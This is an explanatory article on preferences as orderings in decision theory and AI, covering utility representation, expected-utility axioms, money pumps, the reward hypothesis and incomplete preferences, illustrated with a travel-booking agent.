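# Preferences as Orderings in Models of Agents, and Richer Alternatives

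## How an ordering models preference

In decision theory and economics, a preference is a comparison. An agent, which can be a person, a firm or a piece of software, prefers one option to another when it considers the first more desirable or more worth choosing. The standard model combines an agent's comparisons into one ordering, which specifies, for any two options, which one the agent considers at least as good as the other, and allows ties. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, describe this as the usual assumption in work on both artificial agents and human beings.

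Through most of the nineteenth century, economists largely agreed that people choose by comparing amounts of pleasure, and that their preferences follow from those amounts. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should make do with ordering options as better or worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), this argument made preference the basic notion. Utility became something that theorists construct from preferences. Much of the later dispute is about what such an ordering leaves out and whether an agent has to rank every pair of options.

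### The preference relation

Take a travel-booking agent, a program that buys tickets on a traveller's behalf. It has three ways of getting the traveller to a meeting.

| Option | Price | Duration | CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, a flight | 80 euros | 4 hours | 180 kg |
| F-minus, the same flight with a 10-euro fee | 90 euros | 4 hours | 180 kg |
| T, a train | 120 euros | 9 hours | 20 kg |

F and F-minus differ only in price, so an agent that cares at all about the traveller's money prefers F. T is much harder to rank, because it costs 40 euros more than F and takes five hours longer, but saves 160 kg of CO2.

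The model starts from a single preference relation, "at least as good as", written ≿. The relationship between two options A and B depends only on whether A ≿ B and whether B ≿ A.

| A ≿ B? | B ≿ A? | How A and B stand |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strict preference for A (A ≻ B) |
| no | yes | strict preference for B (B ≻ A) |
| yes | yes | indifference (A ∼ B) |
| no | no | preferential gap |

Indifference and a preferential gap look alike from outside because the agent strictly prefers neither option in either case. They differ in that any improvement to one option makes an indifferent agent prefer it, while an agent with a preferential gap can still lack a preference after a small improvement.

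An ordering in the standard sense is complete and transitive. Completeness means that for every A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A (or both), which excludes the last row of the table. Transitivity means that if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. Such a relation is a complete ordering, which mathematicians call a total preorder and many decision theorists call a weak order.

Because ≿ is transitive, strict preference is too. Suppose the agent strictly prefers T to F and F to F-minus. Then T ≿ F-minus by transitivity. If F-minus ≿ T also held, then combining it with T ≿ F would give F-minus ≿ F, which contradicts the strict preference for F over F-minus. So T ≻ F-minus.

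Given F ≻ F-minus, completeness and transitivity together leave only five possible positions for the train (T): above F, level with F, between the two flights, level with F-minus, or below both. If only transitivity is required, T can also be unranked against both flights, unranked against F but better than F-minus, or unranked against F-minus but worse than F.

### From an ordering to numbers

A utility function assigns each option a number so that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≿ B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that, for a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the preference relation is complete and transitive. Both conditions are necessary because any two numbers can be compared and "greater than or equal to" is transitive. The simplest way to show that they are sufficient is to construct a utility function by assigning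 each option the number of options, itself included, that it is at least as good as.

A's count is at least as high as B's exactly when A ≿ B. If A ≿ B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as, so A's count is no lower than B's. If A ≿ B fails, then B ≿ A by completeness, so B's count includes every option that A's does. It also includes B itself, which A's does not, so B's count is higher.

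An agent that ranks F first, F-minus second and T last gets the numbers 3, 2 and 1. An agent that looks only at emissions ranks T first and the two flights equal, so T gets 3 and each flight gets 2, because each is at least as good as itself and the other flight. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) build their utility function differently in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*. They give 1 to the worst options, 2 to the worst of those that remain, and so on, so for the emissions-minded agent each flight gets 1 and T gets 2. Both assignments are correct, as would be −7 for each flight and 100 for T. Only the order of the numbers carries information, so any relabelling that preserves the order represents the same preferences.

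Such a function is also no evidence that the agent has numbers in mind. Osborne and Rubinstein are explicit that a utility function implies only that someone could derive the preferences from it. They give the example of a person who wants to sit as far back in a cinema as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. The cinema has 40 rows of 50 seats, and the construction hands out the numbers 1 to 2,000, though the person need never think of anything but rows and columns. (For infinite sets, completeness and transitivity are not enough. If price and duration could vary continuously and the agent gave price absolute priority, no utility function would represent its ordering.)

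A single utility function cannot represent a preferential gap. If the agent does not rank T against F, the function must still assign T a number above, below or equal to F's, and each of these represents a comparison that the agent does not make.

### Lotteries and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

An ordering alone is often not enough for an agent to choose under risk. Suppose that by evening the airline will either drop the 10-euro fee or sell its last seat. The agent can pay now and get F-minus for certain, or wait and get F if the airline drops the fee and T if it sells the seat. The agent ranks F above F-minus and F-minus above T, but this ranking does not determine whether it should wait.

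The counting numbers don't determine whether waiting is better than F-minus. If each event has a probability of one half, waiting averages (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the same as F-minus. But 10, 2 and 1 represent the same ordering as 3, 2 and 1, and with those numbers waiting averages 5.5, well above the 2 for F-minus.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, got round the difficulty by requiring the agent to order lotteries as well as sure outcomes. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, and pA + (1 − p)C denotes the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The utility of F-minus can then be found from the probability of F at which the agent is indifferent between waiting and paying the fee. If that probability is 0.9, setting u(T) = 0 and u(F) = 1 fixes u(F-minus) at 0.9. Setting u(T) = 10 and u(F) = 20 instead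 would fix it at 19. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale, but the ratios between the gaps are fixed. On either scale, the step from F-minus up to F is one ninth of the step from T up to F-minus.

This procedure assumes that the agent values a lottery at the average value of its prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used four axioms to identify the preferences that fit this assumption. In the axioms, A, B and C now stand for lotteries, and a sure outcome counts as a lottery with probability 1.

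| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | the agent ranks every two lotteries or holds them equal | A ≿ B or B ≿ A |
| Transitivity | rankings chain together | if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C |
| Independence | mixing two lotteries in equal proportion with any third one leaves their order alone | if A ≿ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p from 0 to 1 |
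| Continuity | a middling lottery is exactly as good as some mixture of a better and a worse one | if A ≿ B ≿ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B for some p from 0 to 1 |

Independence means that adding the same chance of the same outcome to two options doesn't change how they compare. For instance, if F is at least as good as T, it remains so when each booking carries the same one-in-ten chance that the organisers cancel the meeting. Many people violate this axiom in a pair of choices devised by the French economist Maurice Allais, yet they don't seem irrational to most observers.

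Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them, however small, is worth taking for an ordinary gain. Some people doubt this too, since many think they would never risk their lives for 10 dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a 10-dollar bill, which carries a very small risk of death.

Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, including lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries. The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u on the outcomes such that

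A ≿ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B),

where EU(A), the expected utility of A, is the sum over the possible outcomes of each outcome's probability times its utility. The function is unique up to a positive linear transformation: any other function v that does the job has the form v = a·u + b with a greater than zero. The scale on which T is 10 and F is 20 comes from the first one by v = 10u + 10.

The theorem shows that two descriptions of an agent are equivalent, but it gives no independent reason to think that any agent fits either of them, or ought to. It assumes completeness, so an agent with a preferential gap between F and T cannot be represented as maximising expected utility. The theorem does not establish whether the gap makes such an agent worse off. Arguments that it does, such as money pumps, need further premises about how the agent behaves over a series of trades.

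The utilities also cannot be compared across agents. Two travellers may order every lottery over F, F-minus and T in the same way, even though one dreads nine hours on a train and the other barely minds. Setting T at 0 and F at 1 for both is a choice of scale and does not mean that the difference between F and T matters equally to them.

### From predictions to choices

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries come with their probabilities attached, and most real choices do not. An agent has to supply its own predictions, and only then does its ordering have anything to work on. The statistician Leonard Savage, in a theory published in 1954, separated the two ingredients with a device that is now standard. He distinguished outcomes, which the agent cares about, from states of the world, which it is uncertain about and cannot control. An act is then a function that assigns an outcome to each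 state. The booking agent's problem has two acts and two states:

| Act | The airline drops the fee | The last seat sells |
|---|---|---|
| Pay now | F-minus | F-minus |
| Wait | F | T |

The agent predicts the outcome of each action in each state, weights the outcome's utility by the state's probability, and compares the totals. With the utilities above, paying now is worth 0.9 for certain. If the agent thinks the fee will be dropped with probability 0.8, waiting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so the agent pays now. If it thinks the probability is 0.95, waiting is worth 0.95, so it waits. The change in belief reverses its ordering of actions without changing its ordering of outcomes, so "the agent prefers waiting" is a claim about both its beliefs and what it wants.

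Savage also showed that if an agent's preferences over acts satisfy his axioms, one can work backwards from them to a utility function and a unique set of probabilities, which theorists usually interpret as the agent's desires and beliefs. This requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including acts nobody could perform, such as going for a walk that turns out wet and miserable whether or not it rains.

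An agent may also order whole plans, which specify a response to each thing that might happen. An example is "Wait until six, then take the flight if the fee has gone and the train if it has not." An agent can judge a plan as a whole, by the outcomes it could lead to, or judge each step as it comes. An ordering of outcomes does not by itself determine which it does, and for an agent with preferential gaps the difference can affect which outcome it reaches.

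What remains is the step from ordering to choice, and there are two natural rules for it. One is to pick a best option from the menu, meaning the set of options available at that choice. X is best if X ≿ Y for every Y on the menu. The weaker rule is to pick a maximal option, one to which no available option is strictly preferred. (Osborne and Rubinstein, like many economists, use "maximal" for what is here "best", which makes no difference to their results because they assume completeness.)

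The two rules select the same options when the ordering is complete, but they can differ when it has gaps. If the agent does not rank T against either flight, the menu of all three has no best option, since neither F nor T is at least as good as the other. F and T are both maximal. The agent rules out F-minus because F is available and strictly better. Its preferences do not determine a choice between F and T, so it might choose at random, follow a default or ask the traveller. If F is not on the menu, F-minus and T are both maximal.

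Every finite menu has a best option if and only if the preference relation is complete and contains no cycle of strict preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A, or a longer loop). Having a maximal option on every finite menu requires only the absence of such cycles. An agent with incomplete preferences can therefore still choose by them, provided that it settles for maximal options.

### What the relation stands for

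The plausibility of the axioms depends on what "at least as good as" refers to in the agent, although the mathematics does not. At least three readings are in use. A preference may be a disposition to choose, for example to book F if offered F and T. It may be a judgement that one option is better, which explains the choice but is distinct from it. Or it may be a liking, as when a traveller enjoys trains but judges that the flight is better because of the meeting, and books the flight. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, in a passage that Cailloux and Destercke quote, based measurement on an "immediate sensation of preference", which sounds closest to liking, although they also expected the individual to be able to say which of any two events he prefers.

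According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take the judgement reading. Completeness is then a substantial demand, because someone may well have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. If preferences are only dispositions to choose, and the agent must always choose something, completeness holds automatically. But it is also much less interesting, because it then implies nothing about how the agent evaluates its options.

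Philosophers disagree about whether software has preferences at all, but the formal model can be used on either view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, those who hold that preferences are states of mind attribute them to humans and perhaps to higher animals, but not to machines, plants or institutions. They allow that a machine's behaviour may still fit the pattern of choice from a preference relation. Functionalists identify preferences by their role in producing behaviour, so on their view a booking program could have preferences in the ordinary sense.

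What preferences are is a separate question from how to discover them. Revealed preferences are preferences an observer infers from choices. Under the simplest rule, X counts as at least as good as Y if the agent chooses X from some menu that also contains Y. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, so that economists could stop referring to mental states, though most of them did not go that far.

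Not every pattern of choice reveals an ordering. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice*, an agent with a finite set of options chooses as if it were seeking a best option under some complete ordering if and only if its choices obey the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, if the agent would choose X from a menu containing Y, then it never accepts Y from another menu containing both without also accepting X. A program that books only F when the menu is F and T, but only T when F-minus is added, breaks the axiom, so no ordering of the three options reproduces its choices.

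Inferences from choice can be wrong or incomplete even when the axiom holds. An observer who sees the program book F may conclude that it ranks speed above emissions, when it chose F because it predicted a rail strike. An agent that books F one week and T the next may be indifferent between them or may have a preferential gap, but the simple rule classes both as indifference. Choices also provide no evidence about preferences between things that nobody can choose between. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that a person can have preferences about the weather, or about what she would have done had she lived 3,000 years ago.

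Stated preferences, the answers an agent gives when asked, cover these cases. One can treat the answers as reports on an inner attitude or simply as more behaviour. However, the form of the question shapes what the agent can express. Osborne and Rubinstein introduce the preference relation through an imaginary questionnaire that offers three replies for each pair of alternatives: I prefer x, I prefer y, or I regard them as equally desirable. They assume that the individual answers every question. The questionnaire does not offer the reply "I cannot compare them", so the resulting preference relation is complete by design.

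The purpose of a model determines which kind of evidence should count for more. Cailloux and Destercke describe a recruiter who wants to model her firm's hiring and finds that past decisions were biased against applicants from one social group. If she wants to predict next year's hires, the model should include the bias, but if she wants a procedure that she would endorse on reflection, she has to build a model that contradicts her data.

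## The case for a complete and transitive ordering

The case for the standard model starts with the need to act. When the booking agent is offered F and T, it buys one ticket or neither, and buying neither is also an option. If preferences are dispositions to choose, this is enough to make them complete.

Forced choices can be cyclic, and they can't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, so they don't establish that an agent's preferences form a complete and transitive ordering. Defenders of the standard view therefore need separate arguments against cycles and gaps. The best-known argument in both cases is a money pump, and the one against cycles is older and simpler.

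### Money pumps for cyclic preferences

Suppose the traveller can also go by bus.

| Option | Price | Duration | CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 80 euros | 4 hours | 180 kg |
| Train | 120 euros | 9 hours | 20 kg |
| Bus | 50 euros | 14 hours | 30 kg |

Suppose also that the agent prefers whichever of two options does better on more of the three criteria. It then prefers the flight to the train (cheaper and faster), the train to the bus (faster and cleaner) and the bus to the flight (cheaper and cleaner). Each comparison looks sensible, but together they form a cycle.

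The agent holds a flight ticket. A trader offers the bus in exchange for the flight and 1 euro, and the agent accepts. The trader then offers the train for the bus and 1 euro, and finally the flight for the train and 1 euro. The agent accepts both times and now has the ticket it started with and 3 euros less. The money already spent is the same whichever of the three options the agent chooses, so the trader can begin again.

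An agent that knows which offers are coming can escape the money pump. Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher who defends all the axioms of expected utility theory in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), shows how it can do so by backward induction, or reasoning from the last offer to the first. At the third offer, the agent would have the train and would pay to switch to the flight. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with the flight and 3 euros poorer. It would rather keep the bus and be only 1 euro poorer, so it would refuse the second offer. The first offer is therefore a choice between keeping the flight and getting the bus for 1 euro, and the agent takes the bus, which it prefers even at that price.

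Wlodek Rabinowicz answered this in *Money Pump with Foresight* with a more persistent trader. In Gustafsson's version, the trader repeats any offer that the agent refuses, up to three offers in all. If the agent refuses to swap the bus for the train at the second offer, the trader offers the swap again, and the agent accepts this last offer. So at the second offer the agent is choosing between the flight with 3 euros gone and the train with 2 euros gone, and it keeps trading because it prefers the flight. If the agent refuses the first offer, the trader repeats it, and the agent goes from flight to bus to train, since it prefers that to refusing again and finishing with the bus. At the start, then, the choice is again between the flight for 3 euros and the train for 2. The agent chooses the flight and pays three times, knowing the outcome in advance.

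This pump has a weak point. The agent has to predict what it would do after moves that it considers irrational, and it has to assume that it would be rational from then on. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, call that assumption implausible and design a pump that does without it. In the form that Gustafsson later used, the trader announces three offers, and accepting any of them ends the dealing:

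1. the same flight with a 1-euro fee, in place of the free-of-charge ticket the agent holds;
2. if the agent refuses, the train in place of the flight;
3. if it refuses again, the bus in place of the flight.

An agent could keep its flight for free by refusing every offer. But at the third offer it would swap the flight for the bus, which it prefers. At the second offer it would therefore be choosing between the train and the bus, and would take the train. So at the first offer it is choosing between the train and the flight with a one-euro fee, and it pays the fee to stop itself from later swapping the flight for the train.

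Here the agent needs to trust itself only at points it can reach without making a mistake. Suppose it could reach the third offer without a mistake. It would take the bus there, so refusing the train at the second offer would be a mistake. But it must refuse the train to reach the third offer, so it cannot get there without a mistake. The same reasoning, applied one step earlier, shows that refusing the first offer is a mistake. If the agent's preferences stay the same when the same small charge is added to every option, as they do in the travel case, Gustafsson can lengthen the series of offers until the agent pays over $1,000,000 for something it already had.

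A critic can deny one of the premises. Gustafsson assumes that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still reach. A resolute agent, which makes a plan at the outset and sticks to it, rejects this assumption and so keeps its flight. Gustafsson replies that resoluteness has problems when spelled out in detail. A critic might also say that a flight with a fee is a different outcome when the agent could have had it free. Gustafsson answers that without limits on such redescription, no sequence of choices would count as irrational. This seems right, though where the limits lie is debatable.

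He also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force an agent to pay for nothing in some conceivable series of offers, however unlikely. His reason is that rationality should not be a matter of luck. He says outright that he is not trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. I think most readers will find this at least respectable as an account of what rationality requires, but using it to forecast what agents will be like requires a further premise about which offers they meet.

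The pump rules out cycles of strict preference, but this falls short of establishing transitivity. An agent might prefer F to F-minus but be indifferent between T and each of them, which violates transitivity without forming a strict cycle. Gustafsson's argument against such preferences relies on the fact that making one of two tied options worse breaks the tie. If the agent is indifferent between T and the flight at 80 euros, it prefers T to the flight at 81. If it is indifferent between T and the flight at 90, it prefers the flight at 89 to T. It also prefers the flight at 81 to the flight at 89, which completes a cycle of strict preference. The argument fails if the ties are replaced by preferential gaps, because a change of 1 euro need not then create a preference. The pump for transitivity therefore depends on completeness, which requires a separate pump.

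### The uses of a single scale

Another argument for the ordering is convenience. A cinema with 2,000 seats has 1,999,000 pairs of seats, but 2,000 numbers are enough to record a complete ordering of the seats.

Utilities also let an observer predict new choices. Suppose the booking agent's utilities are 1 for F, 0.9 for F-minus and 0 for T. It must choose between a 60 per cent chance of F and a 50 per cent chance of F-minus, with T otherwise in both cases. The expected utilities are 0.6 and 0.45, so it should take the F lottery, and the model is wrong if it doesn't.

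A complete and transitive ordering also makes optimisation simpler. A simple search can look at the options one at a time, keep the best so far and discard the rest. In the cinema example, this takes 1,999 comparisons. Discarding is safe because, by transitivity, any option that beats the current best also beats everything the current best has beaten. With the travel cycle, the same search returns whichever option it examines last. With preferential gaps, the search has to keep a list of all the maximal options.

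*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) adds that a utility function helps designers by separating what they want from how the environment works. A designer can score the outcomes and let the algorithm find out how to reach them, which helps most when the environment is complex or unknown. These are good reasons to build an agent around an ordering, but they are no reason to think that an agent without one has made a mistake.

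### Omohundro's argument about self-improvement

Steve Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems, was working on self-improving software. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he used the money pump to predict that self-improvement would lead systems of any design towards a single architecture, the maximiser of expected utility. In a talk at that year's Singularity Summit (*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, 2007), he conceded that an AI with a complicated history need not obey anyone's axioms, but he thought it a much stronger argument that disobeying them leaves the AI worse off.

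Omohundro called such a cost a vulnerability, meaning anything that uses up resources with no benefit by the system's own standards. His example is someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so drives round the bay for ever. Animals have vulnerabilities too. A bird once spent a month attacking its reflection in the bumper of his family's car. Evolution would have removed that habit only if shiny bumpers had been common where the bird's ancestors lived. Omohundro argued that a self-improving system would look for its vulnerabilities in advance, including those in situations it had never met, and would have an incentive to repair each one it found. A forecast needs this premise, although Gustafsson's argument does not.

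The formal argument is in an appendix to the paper, and Smith (2008) summarises it in *Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral behavior*. An agent with cyclic preferences loses resources to anyone who trades with it round the cycle. An agent that values a lottery above the probability-weighted average of its prizes loses money to a bookmaker, who sells it the lottery and buys back the prize for less on average. The conclusion is that an agent with neither fault acts as if it were maximising expected utility.

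The argument does not address completeness. Smith treats "transitive" and "acyclic" as the same thing, but an agent that prefers F to F-minus and does not rank T against either has no cycle and no complete ordering. The bookmaker example does not establish completeness either, because it assumes that the agent already puts a definite value on each prize. An agent can also remove a cycle in more than one way. The booking agent could reverse its preference for the bus over the flight, which would give it a complete ordering. Or it could stop ranking the bus against anything and keep only its preference for the flight over the train, which would leave its preferences transitive but incomplete. An incentive to remove cycles does not favour one repair over the other, so Omohundro's conclusion needs a further argument that incompleteness itself leaves an agent worse off.

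### Goals as sums of reward

So far each option has been a single outcome. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acts repeatedly and receives a numerical reward after each step. It learns to maximise the expected total reward. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising such a total. David Silver and colleagues made the related claim in *Reward Is Enough* (2021) that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. They also held that one scalar signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, a view that *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) quotes and disputes.

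*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions under which Sutton's hypothesis is true. It defines a goal as a preference relation over lotteries whose prizes are histories, meaning finite sequences of observations and actions. One policy, or rule for acting, is better than another if the agent prefers the histories the first policy produces from some length onwards.

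If the relation satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a reward always exists. The reward for each step can be the amount that step adds to the utility of the history so far. But computing it may require remembering the entire history. Practitioners usually want a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. To get one, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom about timing.

Write t·A for the step t followed by the lottery A. The axiom requires a discount γ(t), between 0 and 1, such that for all A and B

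u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)).

In words, putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference in utility between them, by a factor that depends only on the step, but may never enlarge or reverse it. Bowling and colleagues state the axiom as an indifference between lotteries so that it does not presuppose utilities. Suppose t is an hour's wait with a discount of 1. A coin toss will decide whether the traveller gets the flight or the train, and the wait must come before one of the two. The axiom requires the traveller to be indifferent about which one it comes before, however much they prefer the flight.

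Their theorem is that a preference relation satisfies all five axioms if and only if its utility function has the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

where h is any history, r(t) is the reward for step t and the empty history has utility 0. Applied step after step, the formula gives a discounted sum of rewards. The result also covers the common case in which the preferences belong to a designer and the agent merely receives the reward.

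The timing axiom excludes some ordinary goals. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent with two states and two actions whose task is to use each action in exactly one state. In travel terms, the client wants to fly one way and take the train the other, in either order. Let a and b be the rewards for flying and taking the train on the way out, and c and d the corresponding rewards on the way back.

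| Way out | Way back | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| flight | train | yes | a + γd |
| train | flight | yes | b + γc |
| flight | flight | no | a + γc |
| train | train | no | b + γd |

The scores of the two acceptable trips add up to a + b + γ(c + d), and so do the scores of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable trips scored higher than both unacceptable ones, their sum would have to be larger. So no choice of a, b, c and d expresses the task, and Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount or the way one state leads to the next does not help. The timing axiom is the one that fails here. The train back is better after a flight out, but the flight back is better after a train out. Whichever way back the agent prefers before it sets off, one of the two ways out reverses that preference.

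The designer can fix this by having the state record how the traveller went out. "Returning after a flight" and "returning after a train journey" are then separate states, and a reward of 1 for changing transport solves the problem. The example refutes the claim that a reward can express every goal over whatever states the designer starts with. However, recording history can greatly increase the number of states. A journey of ten legs with two ways of making each has 1,024 possible histories, and Abel and colleagues doubt that it is reasonable to learn rewards over whole histories.

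Abel and colleagues also tested how often the problem arises by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, a Markov reward could express only some of the sets, and the share it could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This shows that inexpressible goals are not isolated exceptions, but it doesn't show how common they are in practice, because random tasks are a poor guide to the tasks people set. Designers can check a particular case with the paper's efficient algorithm, which finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

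Extra memory does not help with every goal. A firm might want its staff to travel as fast as possible, provided that expected emissions stay at or below 100 kg a trip. F produces 180 kg and T produces 20 kg, so a coin toss between them averages exactly 100 kg, and the firm prefers the coin toss to F for certain. Mixing each of these options equally with T turns the coin toss into a one-in-four chance of F, averaging 60 kg, and F for certain into a one-in-two chance of F, averaging 100 kg. Both are within the limit, so the firm now prefers the second, which is faster on average. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure and conclude that such constrained objectives do not always fit their notion of a goal.

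One can draw the opposite conclusion, that firms plainly do have such goals, so the hypothesis is false as Sutton stated it. The theorem is compatible with both readings. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the axioms as restrictions that a designer accepts, perhaps without noticing, by using a reward at all. The axioms again assume completeness, so they exclude goals with incomparable parts, among others.

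More recent work has mostly examined the axioms one at a time. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives conditions for telling when a Markov reward can express a task with several objectives. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) proves that the fifth axiom, which concerns timing, is equivalent to a property of the utility function alone when the other four hold. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* drops the continuity axiom, and without it a reward may need more than one component.

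Many learning algorithms give the agent a bonus for keeping its actions random, so it prefers a coin toss between two equally good actions to either one for certain. The independence axiom forbids this preference if it applies to every lottery, including the agent's own random choices. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the axiom only to chance events in the environment, and the bonus then follows from the axioms.

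*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) accepts Bowling's theorem but separates the axioms from the assumptions that connect them to behaviour, such as the rule for comparing policies by their long-run histories. Those assumptions also have alternatives, which have not yet been fully explored.

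## Incomplete preferences and sets of utility functions

In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann called completeness, the requirement that an agent rank every pair of lotteries, "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory (quoted in Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*). Real people violate completeness, as they do other axioms, but Aumann also found it hard to accept even as an ideal.

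Someone who shares the doubt can drop completeness and keep the other axioms (whether a clever series of offers could exploit the resulting gaps is a separate dispute). *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, by Bales, Cohen and Handfield, gives two reasons why a rational agent might have gaps. First, everyday examples of gaps don't look like mistakes. Second, agents are finite, and keeping preferences consistent over infinitely many possible outcomes might take infinite computing power, which a rational agent can't be required to have. The second reason is weaker, because a short formula such as "price plus 10 euros an hour" ranks every conceivable trip, so the case for gaps depends mostly on the examples.

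### The small-improvement test

In the gravest of these examples, your mother is in the path of a flood and your father is in the path of an avalanche. You can save only one of them, and you have no preference about which. Then you remember that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims, but not to relatives of avalanche victims. You would rather have the counselling than not, and you would get it by saving your father, but this doesn't settle whom to save. Trivial choices can follow the same pattern. If someone is torn between a picnic and bowling, a ten-cent rise in the tram fare to the picnic need not make them choose bowling.

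Cases like these distinguish a gap in preferences from a tie, because any improvement to one option would break a tie. If the booking agent has no preference between F-minus and T, and still has none after the airline drops the fee, then it was not indifferent between them to begin with, unless its preferences are intransitive. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes such attitudes as "insensitive to mild sweetening". The philosopher Joseph Raz called this insensitivity the "mark of incommensurability", as Francis and Gustafsson (2025) note in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*.

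The test can reveal a gap in the agent's preferences but can't confirm indifference. If the improvement does create a preference, the agent may have been indifferent, or it may have had a gap so narrow that 10 euros closed it.

### Three readings of a gap

The agent may not have made up its mind about F and T, and would rank them with more thought or more information. Sometimes a pair is unranked because the observer hasn't learned enough about the agent's preferences. Cailloux and Destercke describe methods that start with the few answers a person has given and consider every ordering that fits them. The person "necessarily" prefers one option to another if all those orderings rank it higher. Any other pair stays unranked, although the person may have a firm view about it.

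On a second reading, the options are incommensurable, meaning that no common measure makes one better or the two equal, so more thought would not help. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, gives the example of a large college with more opportunities and a small one with a closer community. He doubts that a few more years with an analyst would always uncover a hidden preference.

The philosopher Ruth Chang proposes a third reading. According to Bales and colleagues, she distinguishes the absence of any comparison from "parity", a fourth way two things can compare, alongside better, worse and equal. Parity is something like rough equality. Bales and colleagues treat parity and the absence of comparison alike, and the standard notation cannot separate them. Under all three readings, neither A ≿ B nor B ≿ A holds, so a theorist who wants to record parity has to add a second relation.

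The choice of reading still affects whether the agent should think longer before it books. Thinking longer may help if the agent is undecided, but it would only waste time if the options are incommensurable.

### Many utility functions in place of one

A single utility function can't represent a gap, but a set of functions can. The rule is that

A ≿ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B) for every u in the set.

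If two functions in the set disagree about which option is better, neither option is at least as good as the other.

Suppose the traveller values time at 10 euros an hour but has no exact figure for emissions. The full cost of a trip, in euros, is

price + 10 × hours + w × kilograms of CO2,

where w can be anything from 0.2 to 1. Each value of w gives one utility function, which is the cost with a minus sign in front.

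| Option | Full cost | At w = 0.2 | At w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 120 + 180w | 156 | 300 |
| F-minus | 130 + 180w | 166 | 310 |
| T | 210 + 20w | 214 | 230 |

F costs 10 euros less than F-minus whatever w is, so the agent prefers F. The flight F is cheaper than the train T when w is below 0.5625 and more expensive when w is above it, so F and T form a gap. F-minus and T also form a gap, because their order reverses at w = 0.5. The agent therefore does not rank the flight against the train, with or without the fee. It is enough to compare costs at the two ends of the range of w, because the difference in cost between two trips is linear in w, so an option that is cheaper at both ends is cheaper throughout.

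In this model, with durations and emissions unchanged, the agent prefers the flight to the 120-euro train only if the flight costs 10 euros or less, and prefers the train only if the flight costs 138 euros or more. At any fare in between, it has no preference.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, extended the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to incomplete preferences. If a relation over lotteries satisfies the standard axioms, except possibly completeness, then some set of utility functions represents it, meaning that A ≿ B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high as B's under every function in the set. They proved this for a class of prize spaces that includes every finite set of outcomes, and showed that the set of utility functions is unique in a well-defined sense.

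However, the continuity axiom must be restated, because an agent with incomplete preferences may not consider any mixture of a better and a worse lottery exactly as good as a lottery ranked between them. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, uses a condition about limits instead. If each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, and both sequences converge, then the first limit is at least as good as the second.

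Nau's result also shows that each ranking the agent adds removes functions from the set. If the traveller decides that T is at least as good as F, every w below 0.5625 is ruled out, and a preference for T over F-minus follows. When the agent has ranked everything, one function is left, apart from the choice of scale.

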